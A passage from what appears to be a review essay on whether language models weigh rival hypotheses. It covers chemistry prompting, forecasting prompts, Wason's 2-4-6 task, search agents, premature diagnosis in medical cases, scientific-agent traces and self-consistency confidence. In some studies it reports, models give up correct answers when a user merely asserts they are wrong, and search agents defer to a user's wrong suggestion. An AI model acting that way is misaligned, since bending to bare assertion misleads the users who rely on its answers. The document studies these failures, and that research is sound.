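A larger experiment tested simply asking a model to consider alternatives. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Resonance-8B, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. They started with Qwen3-8B and trained it on reasoning written by a much larger model, Kimi K3. They then trained it on its own output in two stages, first on answers that matched the recorded product and then on pairs of right and wrong answers.

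After each stage, they added one of three instructions to the usual prompt. "Commit" told the model to settle on its first well-supported conclusion. "Consider alternatives" told it to weigh at least two plausible products, check its earlier inferences and revise if a better reading was available. "Think more" told it to work carefully and at length. They tested each condition on 5,000 reactions, with eight answers per reaction. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without the extra instruction.

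| Instruction | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | −1.03 | −0.82 | −0.49 |
| Consider alternatives | +0.14 | −0.69 | −0.46 |
| Think more | −0.90 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| *Accuracy without any of them* | *29.0%* | *38.8%* | *41.3%* |

None of the nine changes was a significant improvement. Six were significant losses, and four of those remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Each condition had so many answers that the experiment would probably have detected a gain of even one point.

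The model's reasoning text suggests that it barely followed the instruction. After stage 1, "consider alternatives" made phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" 2.4 times as frequent, but the average length of the reasoning grew only from 488 to 516 tokens. Aneesh and colleagues also extracted the chemical structures from the model's reasoning. They found that 8.0% of responses moved from one structure to a different one without the instruction, and 7.8% did with it. Although the model had been told to consider two products, it usually did not write down even two structures. This count would miss a rival described only in words, but the reasoning looks very much like ritual, because the model used more phrases of reconsideration while offering hardly any rivals.

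The model could often produce the right product on another attempt, but the prompt did not get it to include those products in a single response. When the researchers sampled nine separate answers after stage 1 and took the most common one, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 46.1%.

Its training is a likely reason. Before training, Qwen3-8B used backtracking phrases in every response, but only 11% of the example texts written by Kimi K3 contained any. Kimi K3 was given the correct product and told to be concise when writing them. Qwen3-8B learned to reason in a single pass, so the result may not carry over to models trained to revise their reasoning.

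The student was still quite willing to change its answers. When told that an answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the student abandoned between 22% and 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. A neutral request to review the work led it to abandon 3% to 6% of its correct answers. Evidence had too little influence on both the student, which gave up correct answers because of a bare assertion, and the Gemini models, which kept an interpretation after decisive evidence against it.

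### Forecasting prompts

Forecasting lets researchers check probabilities as well as answers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability on 100 yes-or-no questions that would resolve in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The study measured the change in Brier score, where a positive number means the prompt made forecasts worse. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227.

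In the main analysis, no prompt helped significantly. Asking for pros and cons changed the score by −0.009, and asking the model to imagine both success and failure changed it by −0.008. A second, simpler analysis found small benefits from three prompts, two of which asked how often similar events happen.

Two prompts clearly did harm. One told the model to reason in Bayesian terms, starting from a prior and updating it, and raised the score by 0.030. The other, which was the closest to listing K hypotheses, raised it by 0.033. It told the model to generate five candidate answers with reasons, evaluate their strengths and weaknesses, and select the most promising.

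Selecting one candidate from the list, the prompt's final step, is a poor way to answer a probability question. If five candidate forecasts range from 20% to 80% and each has something in its favour, the sensible forecast lies somewhere in the middle, and selecting one loses the information in the spread. Forecasts under this prompt were on average 17.5 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the plain request. This difference can't fully explain why the forecasts were worse, because a step-by-step prompt moved forecasts almost as far from 50% without making them worse.

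In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt helped significantly in the main analysis. One prompt, written by expert human forecasters, made forecasts worse, raising the Brier score by 0.023. With this prompt, the model had to state its odds for the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each statement was true, and then give final odds.

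The prompt has a gap that may explain the damage. For an event H and a related statement S,

P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | not S) × P(not S)

The prompt has the model estimate the odds of H given S, but not the probability of S or the odds of H without it. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of bankruptcy (H) if its main customer leaves (S) and a 5% chance otherwise, and the customer has a 10% chance of leaving. The overall probability of bankruptcy is 9.5%. A model that has just written "50%", with no instruction to adjust for the chance that the customer stays, could easily give too high a forecast. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while the models' averages over all the prompts were roughly 42% to 45%, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The harm was also no longer statistically significant in the simpler analysis after correction for multiple tests.

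Forecast accuracy directly measures the quality of conclusions, but the models received only the question, with no news or documents to compare as evidence. The experiment therefore tested whether a prompt could help the models make better use of what they had learned in training.

### Analytic techniques as a sequence of steps

The prompts so far ask for everything in one response. Zhong and colleagues tested an "agent mode" in which a model instead chose techniques from the library of twelve and ran them in sequence, passing each step's results to the next. The library includes the ACH matrix, as well as techniques that build the best case against the leading hypothesis or start from the most diagnostic facts.

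Ratings were higher than with a single response for nine of the fifteen models and lower for six, and more than half changed by fewer than ten points. The large changes depended on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 75 and 129 points in each of the three scientific fields, where a submission contains one hypothesis, but only 9 to 18 points in finance, IT failures and accident investigation, where it can contain several. Kimi K2.5 gained about 200 points in both finance and accident investigation.

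Zhong and colleagues inspected some of the intermediate work and found a recurring fault they call candidate compression, in which a model identifies several plausible explanations during the analysis but leaves most of them out of its submission. The British analysts whose conclusions did not match their own matrices had a similar problem.

The benchmark can't show whether a matrix improves reasoning, because models chose their own techniques and nobody tested the matrix alone. The judge's ratings also don't measure whether a conclusion is accurate or how good the record behind it is.

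### Tying each change of belief to evidence

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, use software to enforce some of the steps that a prompt can only request. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives a research agent, a model that plans and runs its own computations, a permanent register of hypotheses. It works as follows:

1. The agent enters a hypothesis with a prior probability, a written reason for it and an observation that would test it.
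2. It runs a test and attaches the result to the hypothesis as evidence.
3. For a computation or analysis, it certifies that the test was adequate and the result valid. Without this, the register stores the evidence but keeps the probability unchanged.
4. It states a new probability and explains the change.
5. It can mark the hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can also shelve a hypothesis with a stated reason.

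The agent can refine or merge hypotheses only after they have evidence or a verdict attached, and it can't delete anything from the log.

The test problems came from materials science. The agent had to determine which crystal structures a fixed simulation model predicts for a family of compounds, and explain the pattern. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with an agent that had the same computational tools but worked by planning, acting and replanning. Over three runs, 83% of the planning agent's classified steps were tests and none were belief updates. With the protocol, most pieces of evidence led directly to a change in a stated probability.

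Part of that contrast follows from the design. An agent with a dedicated action for updating beliefs will produce updates that a program can count. The planning agent could show a revised belief only in ordinary text, which another model had to classify, and it may well have revised beliefs without writing that down.

The register also doesn't calculate the probabilities. In one case, a hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16 after a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, that drop is justified only if the evidence was about 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The agent never has to state this ratio, so a reader can see what changed the probability but not whether it changed by the right amount. The agent also attaches evidence to one hypothesis at a time, and unlike a matrix, the protocol doesn't require it to assess how well the same evidence fits the rival hypotheses.

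Across the three problems, every hypothesis that began with a prior above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent gave high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it did not test them hard enough. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones had an average prior of 0.81, so a typical one already met the threshold for support when it entered the register.

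Weaker models used the register less fully. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 still produced the ritual listing that the register was built to prevent. It entered three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

In each problem the agent checked its final rule by predicting structures it had not yet examined, which is some evidence for the rules. But Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of those rules with the planning agent's, so although their experiment shows that the agent kept better records, we don't know whether it reached better conclusions.

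*JustDiag!* (2026) describes a system for finding the causes of technical faults. The paper uses one judge model to rate the diagnosis and another to rate the process, including how the system handled alternatives and contradictions. The two scores are not fully separate. Correctness makes up only 40% of the diagnosis score, with the rest going to grounding in evidence, causal coherence and usefulness, and the first judge also sees the list of plausible alternatives. A wrong diagnosis with a careful record could therefore still score fairly well with both judges.

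## Looking for evidence against the leading hypothesis

Many of the models in the earlier experiments received their evidence with the question. A model that searches documents, runs experiments or orders medical tests also chooses which evidence to collect, and its leading hypothesis can influence that choice. If it only runs tests that the hypothesis is bound to pass, it may never see evidence against the hypothesis. Psychologists call the habit of seeking supporting evidence confirmation bias, and a classic experiment on it uses a game with three numbers.

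### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. A natural first guess is "even numbers rising by two", and a natural test is 8-10-12. But that triple also fits Wason's actual rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. The probability of a "yes" is 1 under both hypotheses, so the test isn't diagnostic. Someone who is 90% sure of the narrower rule should still be 90% sure after ten more triples like 8-10-12. Proposing 1-2-3 would distinguish the two rules, because it fits only the broader one.

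According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), six of the participants were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 eventually found the correct rule. The six had averaged 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for participants whose first announcement was wrong.

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that a triple that fits the guess can sometimes refute it. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out how this depends on the relation between the guess and the true rule. In these examples, 2-4-6 fits every guess and every rule:

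| Relation | Guess | True rule | Triples that refute the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess too narrow | Even numbers rising by two | Any rising numbers | 1-2-3 (doesn't fit the guess, but the answer is yes) |
| Guess too broad | Any rising numbers | Even numbers rising by two | 1-2-3 (fits the guess, but the answer is no) |
| Partial overlap | All even numbers | Any rising numbers | 6-4-2 (fits the guess, answer no) or 1-2-3 (doesn't fit, answer yes) |

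Testing a guess with triples that fit it is a poor strategy in Wason's task because 2-4-6 leads people to guess a rule much narrower than the real one. Any triple that fits such a guess also fits the real rule, so it cannot refute the guess. But the strategy is not always a sign of bias, because when a guess is too broad, only a triple that fits it can refute it.

A player can't know in advance which row of the table applies, but can name a rival hypothesis and look for a test where the two predict different results. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent built to do this. Its software freezes each rival hypothesis's prediction before a shared test, so one measurement can support one hypothesis and count against the others. The materials-science register described earlier attached evidence to only one hypothesis at a time.

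### Language models in the number game

Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's task into a text game for language models:

1. The model receives a triple that fits the hidden rule. The triple also fits three other rules that the researchers prepared, such as "all odd" or "the middle number is the largest".
2. The model states its current guess at the rule. Nobody tells it whether the guess is right.
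3. It proposes a new triple and learns whether that triple fits the hidden rule.
4. It goes back to step 2, for 45 rounds in all.

The model succeeds if any of its guesses matches the hidden rule. To measure confirmation bias, a second model translated each guess into a short Python function, and software ran the function on the triple that the player proposed next. If the triple fits the guess, the test is compatible, and otherwise it is incompatible. The measure is

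I:C = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests

counted over all 80 games, up to the first correct guess in each. A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of both.

The paper covers eight models but counts them as eleven because three played both with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes a chain of thought before each reply. All eleven favoured compatible tests, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. Their success rates ran from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o solved 11% of its games, all on its first guess, before running any tests. In the other games, it never found the rule in 45 tests.

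Across models and prompts, success tended to be higher when the ratio was higher. But turning on thinking raised success from 6% to 21% for Qwen3-8B, from 23% to 34% for Qwen3-14B, and from 33% to 41% for Qwen3-32B, while the ratio fell for all three. For Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.50 to 0.14, meaning that about one test in eight was incompatible. Thinking must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses or by inferring more from each answer.

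The ratio is also a rough measure. A failed game contributes 45 tests and a solved one usually around ten, so most of the tests come from failed games. Some hidden rules were also narrow, such as "all numbers end in 1". If a model guesses "descending numbers" and proposes 9-6-3, the test is compatible with its guess, but the answer under that rule would be "no", which refutes the guess.

### Two instructions from psychology

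Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" is an instruction to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test whether that triple also fits the rule. If it does, the feature is probably irrelevant. "Dual goal" is an instruction to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. MED triples are those that don't fit the DAX rule, so the answers "DAX" and "MED" carry the same information as "yes" and "no". But a triple that would have received a "no" is now an example of something the model is looking for.

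The table shows simple averages over the models in each group.

| | No extra instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, six models with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| I:C, with thinking | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Success, five models without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| I:C, without thinking | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The paper's main result, an average rise in rule discovery from 42% to 56%, combines the two prompts and covers only the models with thinking. Without thinking, the dual-goal prompt lowered success, and neither prompt changed the ratio significantly. Most models without thinking wrote only about 5 to 25 tokens per turn, too few to pick a feature and imagine its opposite before replying.

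These prompts worked better than most of those that asked a model to consider alternatives, probably partly because they change what evidence the model gets. A model that proposes a triple it expects to fail may get an answer it could not have got otherwise, while a chemistry model that writes "alternatively" is still working from the same reaction. The ratio doesn't account for the whole benefit, though. The dual-goal prompt raised the ratio much more than thinking in opposites did, but their success rates were nearly the same. In QwQ-32B, thinking in opposites raised success from 50% to 59% and left the ratio almost unchanged.

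A further check suggests that much depends on generating the right hypothesis. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules, told them all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. The models succeeded between 69% and 79% of the time, far more often than with 45 tests and no list, though the comparison is rough because the games weren't identical. With the list, thinking in opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but success rose by only two points in one and not at all in the other. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that better testing had less room to help because the game was easier.

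### Rules about words

Bertolazzi and colleagues built a version of the task with words, so that models couldn't rely on having read about 2-4-6. The player might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have up to 20 turns to work out that the rule is "animals". All three are vertebrates, so a first guess is usually too narrow, and the player can discover this only by testing something outside that guess, such as an insect.

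Across 100 games, GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the twelve models, succeeding in 75%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of those tested without reasoning, at 41%. The more a model proposed items that fit its own guess, the worse it tended to do (a rank correlation of −0.78 across the twelve). Such items made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and between 66% and 82% of tests by the models without reasoning. The stronger reasoning models therefore tested their guesses more critically, unlike the Qwen3 models with thinking turned on. But GPT-5.2-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.1 differ in much more than reasoning, whereas the Qwen3 comparison changes only whether thinking is on. The benchmark also favours testing items that don't fit the guess by design, because its rules are nearly always broader than the first guess.

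A model can also miss a refutation by misinterpreting its results. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) put agents in an environment governed by equations with several variables. Without guidance, the agents often changed several variables at once, so it was hard to tell which one had caused the result. They also tended to settle on an early hypothesis, then build on it or interpret new results as support for it. Agents given structured guidance did better.

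### Training the habit into a model

A user would have to supply the opposites prompt every time. Jhaveri and colleagues used distillation to produce the same behaviour without it. They had a teacher model play 1,600 games under the opposites prompt and saved its response, including its reasoning, on each game's 45 test turns, which gave 72,000 examples. They then replaced the opposites prompt in these examples with the ordinary one and trained a student model to produce the teacher's responses. The examples included failed games but left out the turns on which the teacher guessed the rule, so the student learned how to choose tests. The final evaluation used different rules from those in training.

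| Student | Teacher | Success | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, thinking in opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, thinking in opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, thinking in opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

The larger model did as well after training as it had with the prompt (61%). The small model's gain from its own games narrowly missed statistical significance. The small model gained much more from the larger teacher. The teacher was the same in both rows, so 15 points of that gain came with the opposites prompt.

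The researchers next tested the trained models on the blicket task, where the player has to work out which objects turn on a machine. The habit carried over only in part, and only in the larger model. Qwen3-32B rose from 57% to 77%, but the untrained model reached 86% when given an opposites prompt written for that task. The 8B students gained between two and six points, and none of these gains were significant.

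In mathematics, the smaller model benefited more from training. The models attempted competition problems, and whenever an answer was wrong, the researchers told them so and let them try again, up to five times. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 33% of the 30 problems (10) before training and 60% (18) after it. On the harder BeyondAIME set, it rose from 30% to 40%. Both gains were significant. Qwen3-32B rose from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on BeyondAIME, but neither change was significant.

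It is less clear that this improvement comes from looking for counter-evidence. The researchers supplied the evidence against the model's answer, so the model didn't have to find it. They also compared the models trained on opposites games only with the original models, so other training on long games might have helped too. And they told the model it was wrong only when it was, so the retry test can't show whether this training makes a model more likely to give up correct answers when told they are wrong. The chemistry model in the last section gave up many correct answers this way.

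### Finding, opening and using counter-evidence

An agent that searches documents has more ways to miss evidence than a player in a number game. It may never retrieve the documents that contradict its hypothesis, see them in the search results but not open them, or read them and still give the wrong answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, November 2026) measured these failures separately.

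They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents, and tested ten models on them. The experiment on wrong hypotheses used 200 of these worlds. A typical question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time support the right author, while three later records support a wrong one. The agent can take up to eight actions, which are keyword searches or opening documents. In one condition, the user adds that they think the wrong author wrote the tables but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check.

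The table compares each model's results with and without that suggestion. The first three columns of figures give the drop in percentage points. The last column covers only the trials in which the agent opened counter-evidence, and gives the share in which it still named the wrong author.

| Model | Accuracy | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened it | Wrong author after opening it (without → with suggestion) |
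|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% → 18% |

The two GPT models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence, but when they did open it, they rarely named the wrong author. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved it but opened it much less often. GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 read the counter-evidence and still gave the wrong answer more often than before. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Xiao and Yu left the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, out of this comparison because too many of its responses were missing.

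For the GPT models, the cause may simply be that they searched for the suggested name. The share of Luna's searches that contained it rose from 14% to 79%. A keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it, so Luna may have been looking for support, or it may just have copied the user's words. The search records don't show which.

The suggestion also came from the user, so some of the damage may reflect deference to the user rather than confirmation bias. When the agents stated their own first hypothesis before searching, the effects on accuracy were smaller and less consistent, and the only significant one was a 9.5-point improvement for GLM-5. This isn't a clean comparison either, because those hypotheses had different content and were sometimes right.

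Xiao and Yu then added an instruction to search explicitly for evidence against the current leading hypothesis. The instruction raised the share of trials in which the agent opened counter-evidence by 34.0, 39.5 and 22.5 percentage points in Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next, and raised accuracy by 30.0, 40.0 and 23.0 points. These models had been missing the evidence, and they mostly used it once they read it.

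GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate, although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. It already opened such documents in about three quarters of trials, so the instruction must have changed something other than whether it opened them. Some of the gain may also come from answering in cases where it previously declined to choose, which were about a fifth of trials. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A second instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate, made it open counter-evidence 4.0 points more often and lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points.

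Nobody has established why MiniMax M2.5 got worse, but the instruction may also lead agents away from the right answer. An agent that has already moved to the right author will, if it obeys, look for evidence against that author, and these worlds contain three documents that provide it. If the agent is poor at judging which records are more reliable, it could then switch back. Xiao and Yu call the instruction tests exploratory and ran them on only six models. Still, the MiniMax result shows that we can't tell whether an agent weighs opposing documents by counting how often it opens them.

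Two other experiments in the study tested the effect of what the agent saw earlier. In the first, the opening page of search results always contained the same three documents, and only the order of the right and wrong ones changed. When the wrong document came first, nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order detectably affected only one of them. In the second, the agent's history contained ten search steps towards a dead end. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after ten irrelevant steps of the same length. Seven other models also switched less often, by 4 to 17 points.

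### Diagnosis before the evidence suffices

Agents also have to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis too soon, and Feng, Lu and colleagues measured it in language models in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (September 2026). They split each of 1,050 published case reports into about 26 observations, which the model received one at a time. After each observation, the model could wait for the next or end the case by submitting one of ten candidate diagnoses.

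The study defines the point at which the evidence becomes sufficient as

t* = the first turn t at which C(t) = {correct diagnosis}

where C(t) is the set of candidates still compatible with the evidence at turn t. Before t*, at least one rival is still possible. Three other models marked this point in each case, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. A correct diagnosis submitted before t* counts as premature, because the model hadn't yet seen anything that ruled out the last rival.

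Qwen3-8B submitted too early in 99.1% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often, but many of them kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient, or never answered. Thinking mode raised early submissions to between 94.1% and 99.7% in all seven models tested with it. For Qwen3-32B, they went from 35.3% to 99.6%, and accuracy on answered cases fell from 59.2% to 13.9%. Expected calibration error also rose, so the models were less accurate and their confidence was less reliable. Thinking had helped in the number game, where a wrong guess carried no penalty and the model kept receiving evidence. Here, a model that finds a persuasive argument for a diagnosis after three observations can end the case immediately.

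Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain most of this. In cases where a model was still waiting at t*, it gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. Feng and colleagues also blocked submissions before t*. In cases where a model had originally answered too soon, accuracy then rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. A model should do better with more evidence, but the size of the gain shows how much accuracy these models lost by stopping early.

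Nobody knows t* in a real case, so the researchers also built a system that doesn't need it. The model proposes a diagnosis, and a second call to the same model checks which findings favour it over its rivals and whether any missing information could change the choice. The second call has to quote the findings, and software checks that the quotes match the patient's record. Both calls can consult a reference collection of findings that distinguish easily confused diseases. Accuracy rose in all five models tested, by 12.0 to 51.1 points. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, and much of its improvement came from waiting less, as the share of cases it left unanswered fell from 59.8% to 8.4%. In Qwen3.8-27B, early submissions fell from 50.2% to 14.9%, and accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.6%.

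In a smaller test on 200 cases, removing the reference collection lowered scores by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the reviewer lowered them by 3.5 to 9.0. Information about which evidence was diagnostic helped the models more than a second look did.

A list of candidates can also encourage a model to settle on an answer too soon. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions. The five models they tested still chose one of the remaining answers in 53% to 82% of cases, even though the instructions allowed them to abstain if no option was appropriate. In effect, the models underestimated the chance that every option was wrong. A prompt that encouraged abstention lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it also became less accurate on questions that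 still had a right answer.

### Asking for tests and comparing diagnoses

In the Feng study, the evidence arrived on a fixed schedule. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (July 2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues instead required models to ask for it. They tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from first consultation to planning long-term treatment, and in each round the model could request information one item at a time before giving its assessment.

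The assessment included a score for differential diagnosis, which means comparing the diseases that could explain the findings. This was the weakest component for all 32 models, averaging 43.6%, compared with 58.8% for treatment and 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. The models were better at naming the likely disease than at comparing it with the alternatives. Because the components had different scoring criteria, the size of the gap matters less than its consistency across models.

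Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). Yet the share they obtained fell from about 57% in the first two rounds to 26% in the third, when the genetic results that determine a cancer's subtype became available. Of the diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round, 66% were still not fully right in the third. About half of the diagnoses that were correct at first got worse, mostly because the last round required an exact subtype and the model gave only the broad disease. Some of the apparent failure to revise is therefore a lack of precision. A few models recovered well, including Claude Opus 4.5, which corrected all six of its initial errors.

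The models looked better when judged by their reasoning text. The researchers scored text from 17 models on a ten-point scale used to assess doctors' clinical reasoning, and 91% of the texts reached the threshold for high quality. They describe these scores as unrelated to accuracy in the abstract, but report a moderate correlation of 0.56 in the results. Higher-scoring text tended to accompany more accurate answers, but high scores were too common to guarantee accuracy.

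### Reading the records of AI scientists

Scientific agents propose hypotheses, choose tests and decide when to stop. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that these agents can produce plausible analyses very quickly, while the tests that would have refuted a claim go unrun or unpublished. They propose that agents mainly search for ways a claim could fail.

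*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks mainly required the agent to carry out a procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required it to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contained.

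They coded a sample of the agents' written records, or traces, in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace and labelled its parts as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update of belief or commitment to a conclusion.
2. It then linked the parts to each other, marking for example that a piece of evidence contradicted a hypothesis. Every label and link needed a supporting quote, and software checked that the quote was really there.
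3. The researchers searched the resulting networks for set patterns. A result with no link to any later reasoning, for instance, would be evidence that the agent gathered and then ignored.

On 25 traces, people agreed with the model's coding 95.7% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other.

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and never updated a belief in 71%. In 53%, they stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. In 26%, they revised a belief because evidence had refuted it. They used several independent tests on the same hypothesis in only 7%. The 68% is the share of traces in which agents ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence they ignored.

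The figures also mix different kinds of task. Evidence went unused most often in tasks with a set procedure, in 82% of traces, but an agent following a procedure may have no belief to revise. The rate was 60% in tasks that required working out something hidden, where leaving evidence unused is more serious. Untested hypotheses were more common in these tasks (63%) than overall. An agent may also have used a result without mentioning it in the trace.

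Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the underlying models need to be trained to fix the problem, because better scaffolds (the software that prompts a model and runs its tools) can't fix it. In their statistical analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. Giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run helped with set procedures, but in the harder domains agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

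The case against scaffolds is weaker than the case for training. The study compared only two scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the agent writes its actions. All the coded traces came from one of them. Neither scaffold required the agent to test a rival hypothesis or check its conclusion against conflicting evidence. Feng and colleagues' diagnosis system did require such a check, and it made every model they tried more accurate.

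## How rival answers change a model's confidence

Once a model has its evidence, it has to decide how confident to be in its answer. A plausible rival should lower that confidence even when the answer stays the same. The simplest way to account for rivals in the confidence estimate is to count how often the model gives them as answers.

### Counting the answers

Self-consistency does this by using the most common answer's share of K samples as the confidence. The software ignores the reasoning and groups final answers that mean the same thing. With aᵢ for the answer in sample i and â for the most common answer, the share is

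SC = (1/K) × (number of samples in which aᵢ = â)

Suppose the model answers the server question 20 times, giving database overload 14 times, a bad deployment four times and a network fault twice. The software returns database overload with a confidence of 14/20, or 0.70.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to make answers more accurate. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that people only later began using the share as a confidence score.

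This procedure does not compare the three causes on the evidence. The share would be 0.70 whether all 14 responses had considered a bad deployment and ruled it out or none had mentioned it.

Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives an answer, but not of how likely that answer is to be right. For a share of 0.70, the margin of error is roughly ±0.20 with 20 samples and about ±0.02 with 2,000. If the model tends to misread one line of the server's log, most samples will agree because they contain the same misreading.

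Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, express this difference as an inequality. Let S be the probability that a fresh sample would agree with the model's answer. For answers with a reported confidence of C,

|P(correct) − C| ≤ |average S − C| + |P(correct) − average S|

More samples can shrink the first term on the right, the error in estimating agreement, but not the second, the gap between agreement and correctness. The paper's method estimates agreement from just two responses to each of many unlabelled questions. It records whether each pair agrees and uses the pooled results to adjust the model's confidence scores, without retraining the model. After that, a new question needs only one response. The method substantially improved calibration across five tasks and nine reasoning models of up to 14 billion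 parameters because agreement followed correctness fairly closely there, but its mathematical guarantee covers only agreement.

### When wrong answers agree

Ding measured how well agreement among a model's answers predicts correctness on harder questions. In a graduate course, 53 students drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement predicted whether the majority answer was correct in all twelve sets of results, but never strongly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

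The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers but was not more accurate. On GPQA, its most common answer made up 89% of its answers on average, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions, but GPT-4.1's was correct slightly less often (48% against 52%). GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its answer was wrong in 48% of those.

The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions from April 2025, and GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent but no more accurate. A small check on Claude models, with only ten samples per question, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers.

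Different models can also agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is limited evidence that an answer is right. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of 46 questions wrong, and on ten of them they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model picks each letter, chance would produce about five matches. A few of the questions may be ambiguous or have a faulty answer key, so some of these shared answers may not be errors.

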